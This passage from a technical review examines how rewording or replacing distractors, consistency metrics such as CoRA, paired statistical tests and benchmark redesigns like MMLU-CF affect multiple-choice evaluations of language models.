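Later work found that conclusions about unlearning also depend on how researchers read the model's answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tried to recover biology knowledge that unlearning should have removed. With one kind of adversarial prompt, accuracy was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters but 26.3% when they checked the model's written answers. Brief retraining on other data also restored accuracy, but much less when they scored the options' text than when they compared letters. A repeat of the SARS-CoV-2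 experiment should therefore use at least two of these methods.

A model can also learn how to answer from the test. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other invented authors, although it could not have learned anything about them. It had probably picked up patterns that the two sets of questions share. A rise in accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning.

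### Four measures of changed answers

Two accuracy scores don't show which answers changed. For that, researchers need to match the results item by item. Here is one way that a model's score on 100 items could fall from 80% to 68%:

| | Right with new options | Wrong with new options |
|---|---|---|
| Right with original options | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong with original options | 8 | 12 |

Four measures describe this result:

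- **Paired accuracy gap:** accuracy with the new options minus accuracy with the old ones, on the same items. Here it is −12 points.
- **Flips in each direction:** 20 items went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right.
- **Correct in every version:** the model got 60% of the items right both times.
- **Same-answer consistency:** the share of items on which the model chose the same option both times, whether right or wrong. If it kept the same wrong option on 7 of the last 12 items, the figure is 67%.

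Another model could have the same gap with 12 answers changing from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. Its answers would be much more stable, and it would be correct on both versions of 68% of items instead of 60%.

Same-answer consistency works well when rewording keeps an option's meaning, because "dampness" counts as the same answer as "humidity". If "density" replaces "humidity", the measure makes little sense for a model that chose "humidity", because that option no longer has a counterpart.

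A model can also score high on either consistency measure through a fixed habit. A model that always picks A has perfect same-answer consistency. If each item's key stays at the same letter in every version, that model will also be correct in every version on about a quarter of four-option items. Adding versions in which the key moves to a different letter exposes this habit.

### A score that penalises inconsistency

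Some researchers combine accuracy and consistency into one number. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, proposed consistency-rebalanced accuracy, or CoRA:

- consistency index = 1 − (accuracy on the original test − share correct in every version)
- CoRA = accuracy on the original test × consistency index

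For example, a model with 80% accuracy that gets the same 60% of items right in every version has a consistency index of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 and a CoRA score of 0.64. If that share were 75%, the score would be 0.76.

The researchers created the versions by keeping the question and the key and reordering the options, removing wrong ones or replacing a wrong one with "none of the above". They did not reword any options. A five-option item has 26 versions, including the original. Their results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, were as follows. The last column is calculated from their figures.

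| Model | Accuracy | Correct in all 26 versions | CoRA | Share of original right answers that held in every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 86% |
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 24% |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 42% |
| BioMistral | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 29% |

MedLlama3 and BioMedical Llama3 have almost the same accuracy, but BioMedical Llama3 is clearly more consistent, and CoRA reflects the difference. But the formula penalizes weak models too little. BioMistral's CoRA is nearly three quarters of its accuracy, although only 29% of its right answers stayed right across versions. A model with low accuracy can't have a large gap between accuracy and consistency, so its index stays high. A blind guesser with 25% accuracy and almost no items right in every version would get a CoRA of about 0.19, while a model with 90% accuracy and no items right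 in every version would get only 0.09.

The score also depends on how many versions the researchers use. When Cavalin and colleagues kept only the ten versions with five options, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.74 to 0.77 and MedLlama3's from 0.32 to 0.37. They leave the reason open, but the overlap between the two sets is enough to explain why the scores rose rather than fell. The ten versions are among the original 26, so any item a model answered correctly in all 26 also counts as correct in all ten. CoRA scores are therefore comparable only between tests that use the same set of versions.

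Cavalin and colleagues argue that answering every version of an item correctly rules out random guessing. A guesser with five options would get all ten versions right about once in ten million items. This calculation assumes that the guesses are independent. A model that always picks the longest option would get every version right whenever the correct answer is the longest, without any medical knowledge. The share of items answered correctly in every version is more informative when the versions also change features such as length.

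### Consistency in current models

Two tests from 2026 show how far accuracy and consistency can differ in recent models. Neither varies distractors, so their figures don't predict how those models would do in a distractor stress test.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam above them. The questions come in groups of four, each with one starting question and three variants that have different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the best,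 with 92.4%.

Part of such a gap is unavoidable. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each question right would get all four right only 89% of the time. The researchers also chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, so the test contains a larger share of difficult cases than a random sample of easy questions would.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) used 350 logic questions, each with four reformulations. One question is whether cats are mammals, and one of its reformulations is whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. Some reformulations reverse the correct answer, so a consistent model has to change its reply from "yes" to "no".

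| Model | Base question correct | All five versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini have the same accuracy on the base questions but differ by 26 points in consistency. Most of the difficulty came from changes in logical form. GPT-5.4-mini got both the base question and its passive-voice version right in 98.7% of cases, but in only 72.4% when the rewording used the contrapositive, which turns "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A". These results give little reason to expect large losses from same-meaning rewording, at least for simple yes-or-no questions.

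An overall consistency figure can also hide large changes. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 again got all five versions right in 86.6% of groups, but its result rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation and fell from 92% to 20% on questions about words like "all" and "some". On those questions, it often replied that the answer could not be determined when it could.

### Testing whether a drop is larger than chance

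Janeiro and colleagues published enough detail about one run to work through the statistics. They tested their smallest English model on ARC-Easy with the original options and again with every option reworded. With the reworded options, 102 answers went from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong.

For the English model, 251 items changed between right and wrong, for a net loss of 47 correct answers. That loss is about two percentage points, so the test has roughly 2,400 items, of which about one in ten changed. The Spanish model had nearly the same number of changes, but its accuracy hardly moved because 126 items went from wrong to right and 124 went the other way. Rewording therefore affected both models about equally often, although accuracy alone would show an effect only on the English model.

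McNemar's test checks whether flips in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. Items with the same result in both versions drop out, because they don't favour either version. If rewording made the test neither harder nor easier, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

(right to wrong − wrong to right)² ÷ (right to wrong + wrong to right) = (149 − 102)² ÷ 251 ≈ 8.8

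This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.003, meaning that if both directions were equally likely, an imbalance at least this large would occur about three times in a thousand. The Spanish result gives a statistic of 0.016 and a p-value of about 0.9, so its small imbalance is compatible with chance.

The English model's loss is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 3.2 points. Janeiro and colleagues trained the model from scratch three times, and the average loss was 1.7 points, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run.

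Matching the items makes the test more sensitive. If the two accuracies were treated as coming from separate sets of 2,400 items, the same difference would have a p-value of about 0.13 and could easily be mistaken for noise. Most of the variation in an unmatched comparison comes from some items being harder than others, and matching cancels it out.

A small p-value doesn't show what caused the drop. Giving each distractor its highest-scoring wording means answers can only flip from right to wrong, so a 12-point drop on 2,400 items would mean about 290 flips in that direction and none in the other. McNemar's test would then give an extremely small p-value even for a model with no relevant knowledge, because the coin-toss assumption, that flips are equally likely in both directions, is false from the start. The test is only useful if answers can flip both ways.

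Researchers can also use the expected number of flips to plan the size of a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop at the usual 5% significance level, they need roughly this many items:

number of items ≈ 7.8 × share of items that flip ÷ (accuracy gap)²

If rewording changes whether the model is right on 10% of items, detecting a two-point gap in accuracy takes about 2,000 items, and a five-point gap takes about 300. Researchers should choose the main comparison in advance. If they test each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, about three will appear significant by chance.

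### Why five versions of an item don't count as five items

Using several variants of each distractor measures a model's performance on an item more reliably, but it adds much less information than new items would. If a model hasn't learned what a barometer measures, it will probably do badly on every version of a question about that.

Suppose you copied each ARC-Easy result five times and ran McNemar's test on the copies. There would be 745 flips one way and 510 the other. The statistic would rise from 8.8 to 44, and the p-value would fall below one in a billion, without any new evidence. Real variants of an item differ, but their results are usually correlated. With 200 items, five variants of each and a correlation of 0.8 between results for the same item, the 1,000 results carry about as much information as 238 independent ones.

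The simplest solution is to calculate one number per item. Suppose a model answers the original barometer question correctly in nine of ten runs, but in only eight when "dampness" replaces "humidity" and six when "moisture" does. The two variants average 70%, down from 90%, so the change for this item is −20 points. Averaging these changes over all items gives the paired accuracy gap.

Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in the gap with a bootstrap. A program draws items at random from the test, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original test. It keeps all versions of each drawn item together and recalculates the gap. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps gives a 95% confidence interval. Zhang and colleagues resampled whole questions this way for their correlations.

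Gu and Chen also based their margin of error on the number of groups. With 350 groups, the margin for GPT-5.4-mini's 60.3% is 5.1 points. Using all 1,750 questions instead would have made the result look more precise, with a margin of 2.3 points.

Cavalin and colleagues ran a bootstrap for CoRA, but they resampled the versions and kept the questions the same. The standard deviations were small, mostly about 0.003 or less for CoRA, so the score depends little on which of the 26 versions the program draws. This bootstrap doesn't measure how much the score would change with different medical questions.

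The same approach works for comparing two models. For each item, researchers subtract one model's change from the other's, then average the differences and resample the items. Both models' results for an item must stay together during resampling, because a badly written new option may lower both scores.

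## What a large accuracy drop shows about a model's understanding

People often take a large drop after rewording as proof that a model doesn't understand the questions. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who understands a question gives the same answer after someone rewords its wrong options.
2. The model gives a different answer.
3. So the model doesn't understand the question.

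*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) states almost the same premise about reworded questions: "true language understanding requires stability in answering across diverse phrasings".

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, but only for the questions on which the answer changed. The model in the earlier example, which fell from 80% to 68%, still answered 60 of the 100 questions correctly both times, and the argument gives no reason to doubt its understanding of those 60.

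Understanding a question doesn't guarantee a stable answer, because students who know their subject still misread questions. Anyone who treats a large drop as evidence against understanding can reply that a model doesn't get tired, and that the argument needs only a weaker claim, that those who understand a question seldom change their answer. The drop is then good evidence only if models that do understand would rarely show one, so every other way for a knowledgeable model to lose points weakens the evidence.

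The premise also applies only to same-meaning rewording, because a replaced distractor gives the test-taker a new claim to reject.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as knowing something. Janeiro and colleagues say a model knows a fact if it recognises at least one reasonable wording, while Lunardi and colleagues expect it to recognise all of them. A model that recognises a fact worded with "humidity" but not with "dampness" meets only the first standard. A drop in accuracy after careful rewording is therefore direct evidence that a model is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

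### The score may measure wording

In option-text scoring, a changed "answer" may only mean that one option's text became more common English.

In Janeiro and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell when only the wrong options were reworded but rose when only the correct answer was. If the drop showed that the models understood less than their scores suggested, the rise would show that they understood more. Janeiro and colleagues draw the more favourable conclusion, that many errors came from phrasing rather than a lack of knowledge. Neither conclusion is safe, because picking the highest-scoring wording could produce both changes.

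Defenders of the argument can point out that scores also fall when models see all the options and choose a letter. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 15,858 MMLU questions. When they had Llama-3.3-70B replace words in the questions and all the options with synonyms, accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 points. When they changed the sentence structure but kept the words, it fell by 1.6 points. They conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of language.

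Option-text scoring can't explain every drop. But this experiment changed the question, the correct answer and the wrong options together, which raises a different problem.

### The new items may be harder or faulty

Kostić and colleagues give the example of a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow. The correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, and replacing the words in a name with synonyms usually doesn't produce another name for the same theory. A psychology student might still work out the answer, but the reworded question also tests whether she can work out what the odd wording means.

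The results also suggest that rewording may have damaged some items. Kostić and colleagues report that larger models lost more points on MMLU and conclude that size doesn't make models more robust. But a model that scores close to chance has few points to lose, so the last column below divides each model's loss by how far its original score was above the 25% chance level.

| Model | Original score | Loss with synonyms | Loss as a share of the score above chance |
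|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 9.3 points | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% | 8.1 points | 21% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 points | 20% |

By this measure, the larger models lost slightly less, but the shares are similar given how much the models differ in ability. One explanation may be that the synonyms made about a sixth of the items unanswerable. Every model would then guess on those items and lose about a sixth of its score above chance, which is close to what the two stronger models lost. Alternatively, the models might all have the same trouble with unfamiliar words. Comparing the items each model failed would help separate these explanations. Most models should fail a damaged item, whereas a weakness in the models may affect different items in each one. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of variation when they added meaningless text,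 which affected different questions in different models.

Faulty options can lower people's scores too. *Automatic distractor generation for multiple-choice English vocabulary questions* describes a question that asked for the word closest in meaning to "concept". The intended answer was "idea", and a program had added "notion" as a wrong option. Of 19 highly proficient test-takers, only two chose "idea", while eight chose "notion", which the paper accepts was also right. Losing the mark doesn't show that those eight misunderstood "concept".

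Researchers can look for faults in an item by making it as easy as possible. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) replaces the distractors with names of unrelated cities, which should make the key obvious. If a good model still gets the item wrong, the question may be ambiguous or the key may be wrong. The replacement can also cause the error, for example in a geography question.

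### Knowledge comes in degrees

Most test-takers have partial understanding, but the argument treats understanding as something a model either has or lacks. A simple mathematical model shows how partial understanding affects a score.

Suppose a test-taker has some evidence for each of two options and picks the one with more. Each amount varies at random around its average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently. Let d be the gap between the averages for the key and the distractor. The difference between the two amounts then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, and the test-taker is right whenever it is above zero:

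accuracy = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose the average evidence is 3 for "pressure" and 1 for "colour". The gap is 2, and accuracy is Φ(1.41), or 92%. If "density" replaces "colour" and has an average of 2, the gap shrinks to 1 and accuracy falls 16 points to 76%, even though the test-taker knows just as much about pressure as before.

| Gap d | Accuracy | Loss if the gap shrinks by 1 |
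|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 98.3% | 6 points |
| 2 | 92% | 16 points |
| 1 | 76% | 26 points |

With four options and a gap of 2 to each distractor, accuracy is 82%. Narrowing the gap to 1 for one distractor lowers accuracy to 70%, so a 12-point drop doesn't require an extreme change.

Experimental results suggest that models have partial knowledge. *CLEAR* (2026) varied the number of distractors in medical questions and found that each extra one lowered accuracy, usually by less than the one before. The table compares its figures for Qwen3-4B on the MedQA exam questions with two predictions calculated from the model's score with one distractor. One assumes that the model either knows the answer for certain or guesses blindly. The other assumes that it has the same partial evidence on every question.

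| Number of distractors | Knows or guesses | Measured | Same partial evidence everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 66.3% | 62.6% |
| 3 | 63.1% | 60.7% | 54.3% |
| 4 | 60.6% | 56.3% | 48.5% |

The measured scores lie between the two predictions. The simplest explanation is that the model is sure of some answers and has only weak evidence for others. Both predictions assume that all the distractors are equally tempting, so the fit is only rough.

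The calculation also shows why two models with nearly equal scores can react very differently to a harder distractor. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing mistake in a list of Korean sentences. They kept the same 30 faulty sentences and drew the correct ones either from an easy pool or from a pool that also included harder sentences. Each faulty sentence appeared in 1,000 different lists of each kind.

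| Model | 4 options, easy | 4 options, harder | 100 options, easy | 100 options, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.98% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 85.7% |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 56.6% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 99.8% | 81.2% | 71.4% | 14.0% |

With four easy options, EXAONE scored almost as high as Gemini and higher than A.X-4.0. With harder distractors, it fell well below both. It could evidently identify the mistakes when the other sentences were simple, so it had some knowledge of Korean spelling, but the drop shows that this knowledge was less reliable than the first score suggested.

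The results with 100 options are harder to interpret. EXAONE chose one of the first ten sentences far more often than the mistake appeared among them, which suggests that it was no longer fully comparing the options. Lee and Son also relied on three spell checkers to confirm that the distractors contained no mistakes. Their pool had 750 sentences, so a single overlooked mistake could appear in about 13% of the 100-option lists, which is close to Gemini's 14% error rate with the harder pool.

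The best reply for defenders of the argument is that partial knowledge doesn't explain every drop. If "dampness" provides the same evidence on average as "humidity", the gap stays at 2 and expected accuracy stays at 92%. Random variation could still change whether the test-taker answers correctly on up to about 15% of items, but gains and losses would balance. A clear net loss after faithful rewording therefore needs another explanation, such as unfamiliar words or reliance on familiar phrasing.

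### People also lose points to closer distractors

Test writers have long known that they can make a question harder by choosing wrong options closer to the right one. *Controlling item difficulty for automatic vocabulary question generation* (Susanti, Tokunaga and colleagues, 2017) measured this with 88 Japanese university students and 120 computer-generated English vocabulary questions. Each question asked for the word closest in meaning to a word in a short passage.

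| What the researchers changed | Correct, easier version | Correct, harder version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors closer in meaning to the key | 55.5% | 47.7% | 0.08 |
| More difficult words as distractors | 57.5% | 45.6% | 0.008 |
| More difficult reading passage | 52.4% | 50.7% | 0.71 |

Changes to the distractors mattered more than changes to the passage. The overall effect of similarity could be due to chance, since each version used different target words. But similarity had the clearest effect of the three factors among the most proficient students (p = 0.005) and made no detectable difference to the least proficient (p = 0.93). Susanti and colleagues suggest that weaker students may not notice when two words have similar meanings. If so, the people who choose a close distractor are mainly those who know enough to see that it is close, and choosing it can be a sign of some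 understanding.

In *The Features of Plausible but Incorrect Options* (2023), Ludewig, Schwerter and McElvany studied 924 German fourth graders on a synonym test. They explain that an option's correctness is often a matter of degree. For example, "monarch" is the best synonym for "king", but "crown" can also refer to a king in a sentence about royal property. Wrong options that were related in meaning to the tested word, or spelled like it, made the questions harder and better at separating strong pupils from weak ones.

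*The Impact of item flaws, testing at low cognitive level* found the same combination in a small exam study, in which teachers replaced or removed the weakest distractor in 11 questions. The share of correct answers on those questions fell from 85% to 80%, compared with a fall from 84% to 83% on unchanged questions. The average correlation between answering a revised question correctly and doing well on the exam rose from 0.04 to 0.19, so the lower score was probably a better measure of what the students knew.

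The closest human parallel to the two-option calculation is a memory experiment in *A combinatorial set of 3,125 cartoon characters based on five attributes*. Participants were shown a pair of cartoon characters and had to pick the one they had seen before. They were right 73% of the time when the new character looked different from the old one and 68% when it looked similar. In the formula above, d falls from about 0.87 to 0.66. The participants' memories were equally good in both conditions, but the similar pairs were harder to tell apart.

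All these studies replaced the distractors with different ones instead of rewording them. They show that scores normally drop after such a replacement, even for people with real knowledge, but not that people lose points when a distractor is only reworded, for example from "humidity" to "dampness". To compare models with people on rewording, researchers would have to give both the same faithfully reworded items.

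### Rewording only the question

If a model also loses points when researchers reword only the stem, its problem may have little to do with the wrong options. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* kept every option unchanged and had one 7-billion-parameter model paraphrase the questions that another answered. On about 300 questions from each part of ARC, Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 to 7 points and Mistral-7B lost 6 to 10. Some paraphrases added or left out information, so part of the loss may come from changes in the questions' meaning.

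Lunardi and colleagues did this on a much larger scale. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of nearly 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, again leaving the options unchanged, and tested 34 models. Given the original question and its five paraphrases, models gave more than one answer for 15% to 30% of questions on average, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, 28 of the models did worse on the paraphrased questions than on the originals.

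Lunardi and colleagues call the decline in scores after paraphrasing significant, but its average size is unclear. The models averaged 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase. Their original scores average 59% if each benchmark counts equally and 55% if each question does, so the average loss could be from about one to five points. The models' ranking barely changed.

Small edits to the stem can also change a model's answers with little effect on its score. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making such edits, swapped easily confused words in ARC-Challenge questions. Accuracy hardly changed for any model, but around 50 of each model's answers did.

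Together these studies suggest that many models, especially small ones, are sensitive to wording in general. Kostić and colleagues' results could mean that rewording the options lowers accuracy further. Their synonyms changed the options and lowered accuracy far more than their new sentence structures, which left the options alone in the published example. But only the synonym edits introduced new words, which could also explain the difference. To show a weakness specific to wrong options, researchers would have to reword the stem in one run and the wrong options in another, with the same models, the same items and a similar number of changed words.

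### Solving a question and rejecting its wrong answers

Someone who understands a question should be able to say why the wrong options are wrong. Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding*, tested this in models with 10,576 questions from five English-language exams, including the SAT and GRE. They first measured how well the models solved the questions, then showed them wrong options, each with a rationale, and asked whether to accept or reject them.

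GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were notably worse at rejecting wrong options than at solving the questions. The drop was severe on questions about word meaning, where many wrong options were partly true. On one such task, in which GRE candidates choose two words that each give a sentence the same meaning, GPT-5 had solved about 87% of the questions, compared with an average of 81.5% for five human test-takers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are independent and that a model with high exam scores could still mislead students as a tutor.

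The results suggest that a high score doesn't guarantee that a model can judge each option well. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o accepted many wrong options when it was given them one at a time. But the two tasks in the exam study differ in more than the direction of the question. A rationale can lead a model to accept an option it would otherwise reject, and a model that judges one option at a time can't compare it with a better one. A fairer test would present right and wrong options in the same way, each with an equally persuasive rationale.

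"Independent" is also too strong. If the two abilities were independent, knowing whether a model can solve a question wouldn't help predict whether it can reject the question's distractors. A lower average on the second task doesn't show this, because the abilities can be closely related even if one task is harder.

### Why a stable score doesn't prove understanding

Some models are perfectly stable because their answers don't depend on the question. In Lunardi and colleagues' study, four weak models, including Falcon-7B and two versions of BLOOM, got identical scores on each of the six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. Each probably gave the same option number every time.

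More consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more accurate among larger ones (0.79). Consistency is therefore a good sign only in a model that already scores well, and even then it may have other causes.

A model that has memorised the key will choose it whatever the distractors are. A model can also recognise the key by its style or content without using the question. Ovcharov measured this on the Ukrainian judges' exam by hiding the questions and correcting for each model's tendency to pick options in certain positions. On the items he had filtered to remove such clues, GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points more than this tendency could explain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24 points more. For 14 of the 18 models tested, the gap was at most about three points.

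Such a model could do well on a test that rewords only the distractors. Suppose it rejects "perform various everyday transactions" because the phrase doesn't sound like a statute. "Carry out assorted daily transactions" doesn't either, so the model would still choose the correct answer, and its stable score wouldn't show whether it had used the question.

### Which models lose the most

The table lists results from tests that changed only the wrong options. The large drops occurred mainly in small models and in models released in 2024 and 2025.

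| Model | Year of release | Change to the distractors | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2024 | One made longer, MMLU | −24 points |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | One made longer, MMLU | −2 points |
| o4-mini | 2025 | All made longer, bird photographs | −22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | All made longer, bird photographs | 0 points |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 2025 | Harder ones, Korean spelling, four options | −19 points |
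| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | Harder ones, Korean spelling, four options | −1 point |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | True statements from other items, Ukrainian law | −5 points |

None of these is a test of rewording that keeps the meaning and length the same. Janeiro and colleagues' distractor-only results come closest, but they cover only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

The strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, have no published distractor-only results. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost little accuracy, so their successors seem unlikely to show a large drop on ordinary four-option questions. But o4-mini's loss suggests that a capable model may still be vulnerable to some kinds of change, and a model that scores close to 100% can have a weakness that appears only with harder distractors.

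### Judging a published result

The conclusion to draw from a drop depends on what the researchers changed and on what else moved with it.

| Result | Conclusion it supports | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| With option-text scoring, accuracy falls when the distractors have new wording and rises when the key does | The score depends on wording | Draw the wordings at random, and repeat the test with lettered prompts and written answers |
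| Accuracy falls after same-meaning rewording with every scoring method | The model is unreliable on these items | Give the same items to people who know the subject |
| Rewording the stem costs as much as rewording the distractors | The model is sensitive to wording in general | Reword the options and the stem by the same amount on new items |
| Accuracy falls only when new distractors are closer in meaning to the key | The model has partial knowledge | Use distractors at several levels of difficulty, and compare with people |
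| Most models fail on the same new items | Those items may be faulty or much harder | Have experts check them, and try them with obviously wrong options |
| Many answers change but accuracy doesn't | Individual answers are unstable | Run the original test again to count changes due to chance |
| Accuracy is stable, but the model also does well without the question | The score may not depend on understanding the question | Change the question so that another listed option becomes correct |
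| Accuracy is high and stable, and option-only accuracy is near chance | The model probably uses the question and knows the answers | Ask about the same facts in newly written questions without options |

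## Changing the score, the questions or the format after a failed test

Once a stress test shows that scores depend on the wording of the wrong options, an evaluator can change the scoring, the questions or the prompt, or remove all the options. These remedies address different causes.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Score each option by its best paraphrase | Common or rare phrasing, in option-text scoring | Clues in the options, memory, faulty items |
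| Lower the score for inconsistent answers | None; it only makes the instability visible | Every cause |
| Write new questions and keep them private | Memory of the old questions | Clues in the new options |
| Give all options the same label | Preferences for a letter | The text of the options |
| Remove the options | Every effect of the distractors | Unclear questions, errors in grading |

### Rewriting the benchmark

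*MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement for MMLU that models were less likely to have memorised. The researchers extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from web pages, sampled 50,000, favouring fairly difficult ones, and had three language models check them. They then altered the 20,000 questions they kept. GPT-4o rephrased each stem, a program shuffled the options, and in about half of the items "None of the other choices" replaced a randomly chosen option. The researchers did not reword any options. Half of the questions are public and half are private.

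All of the roughly 50 models they compared scored 3 to 19 points lower on the new test than on MMLU. The top five kept their places, but Qwen2-72B fell from 13th to 20th and Gemma-2-27B rose from 25th to 19th. The researchers read these shifts as a sign of contamination in MMLU. The shifts are weak evidence of that, because only 1.1 points separate 16th place from 20th on the new test, and some of the MMLU scores came from a different prompt or from the corrected MMLU-Redux.

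Their step-by-step results for GPT-4o are more informative:

| Changes so far | MMLU | MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| Stem rephrased | 86.1% | 78.6% |
| Options also shuffled | 85.0% | 77.9% |
| "None of the other choices" also added | 79.8% | 73.4% |

GPT-4o scores 14.6 points lower on the finished MMLU-CF than on MMLU, and 8.2 of those points come from the new questions before any rewriting. The new questions were both less familiar and harder, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Using "None of the other choices" as an option accounts for another 4.5 points, but this option makes questions harder even for a model that has never seen them.

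Rephrasing and shuffling lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.0 points on MMLU and 1.9 points on the new questions. The 1.1-point difference is a rough estimate of how much GPT-4o gained from remembering MMLU's exact form. The same calculation gives 1.6 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. The total effect of contamination could be larger, because a model that learned a fact from a leaked question can still use that fact when the question is rephrased.

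Zhao, Huang and colleagues also gave 40 models questions from MMLU and MMLU-CF and checked whether the models reproduced the options word for word. About a tenth of the models reproduced between 1% and 5% of MMLU's options, while every model reproduced less than 0.2% of MMLU-CF's. But applying the three changes to MMLU also lowered the share reproduced, even though the models remembered MMLU as well as before. A model could therefore remember the original web version of an MMLU-CF question and still pass this check.

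The new questions also have faults. The researchers report 99.5% accuracy after a manual review of 200 questions, but at least three of the 42 sample questions they printed look wrong. In one, about the functions a diode can perform, only "demodulator" is marked correct, although "rectifier", a diode's best-known use, is also an option. In another, about the advantages of electron beam welding, only "welds are clean" is marked correct, although "all of these" is also an option. A third lists two names for essentially the same place, the capital of the Hoysala kingdom in India, but only one is marked correct.

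Random replacement can create more faults because MMLU-CF, unlike WiCkeD, doesn't exempt items whose key is only the best of the listed options. One item asks which of several structures is smallest, and the key is "hydrogen atom". The program happened to replace a distractor. If it had replaced the key, "viroid" would have become a second defensible answer.

Keeping half of the test private protects that half from leaks, but outsiders can't check its answer keys or run a distractor stress test on it. They can watch for leaks in the public half. Before the public half was released, nearly all models scored within one point of each other on the two halves, so a later model's much higher score on the public half would be suspicious. Zhao, Huang and colleagues don't report option-only accuracy for either half.

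### Making labels and positions less informative

Some of the variation in scores on lettered prompts comes from the letters. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) demonstrates this with 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options, one marked correct at random. Nobody can know the answers, so a model should score 25%. The researchers moved the correct option to each position in turn, both in the question and in the five solved examples before it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 95%, because it could copy the position from the examples.

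In the alternative format, every option is labelled with a dash, and the model has to write out the full text of its choice. A small embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning, then finds the listed option closest to that answer. This format lowered gpt-oss-20b's score on the random words to 54%. Most of the 13 models tested scored much closer to 25%.

Nowak and colleagues then measured how much accuracy on five real benchmarks varied as the correct answer moved. Each figure below is the variance with dashes divided by the variance with letters, so a value below 1 means accuracy varied less with dashes.

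| Benchmark | Variance ratio, average of 13 models |
|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.11 |
| INCLUDE (four European languages) | 0.23 |
| ARC | 0.33 |
| GPQA | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.99 |

The overall average is 0.33. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical spread of scores shrinks by about 40%, less than a reader might expect from the "3×" in the abstract. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the new format made no difference on average. Even with dashes, Qwen3-14B scored 67.3% with the options in their original order and 56.6% on average across all 11 arrangements. The researchers acknowledge that their format doesn't correct a model's preference for certain positions.

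It can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to copying. On GPQA, the researchers did not change the solved examples, yet gpt-oss-20b's accuracy still fell from 45.6% to 36.7%, although several other models improved.

Giving every option the same label, such as a dash, can't fix a problem with how distractors are worded, because the model still reads the same option texts. A long distractor stands out just as much after a dash as after a "B", and "air pressure" still shares its words with the options around it. But identical labels can remove some of the noise from a distractor stress test, which makes a real effect of wording easier to detect.

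### Letting the model answer without options

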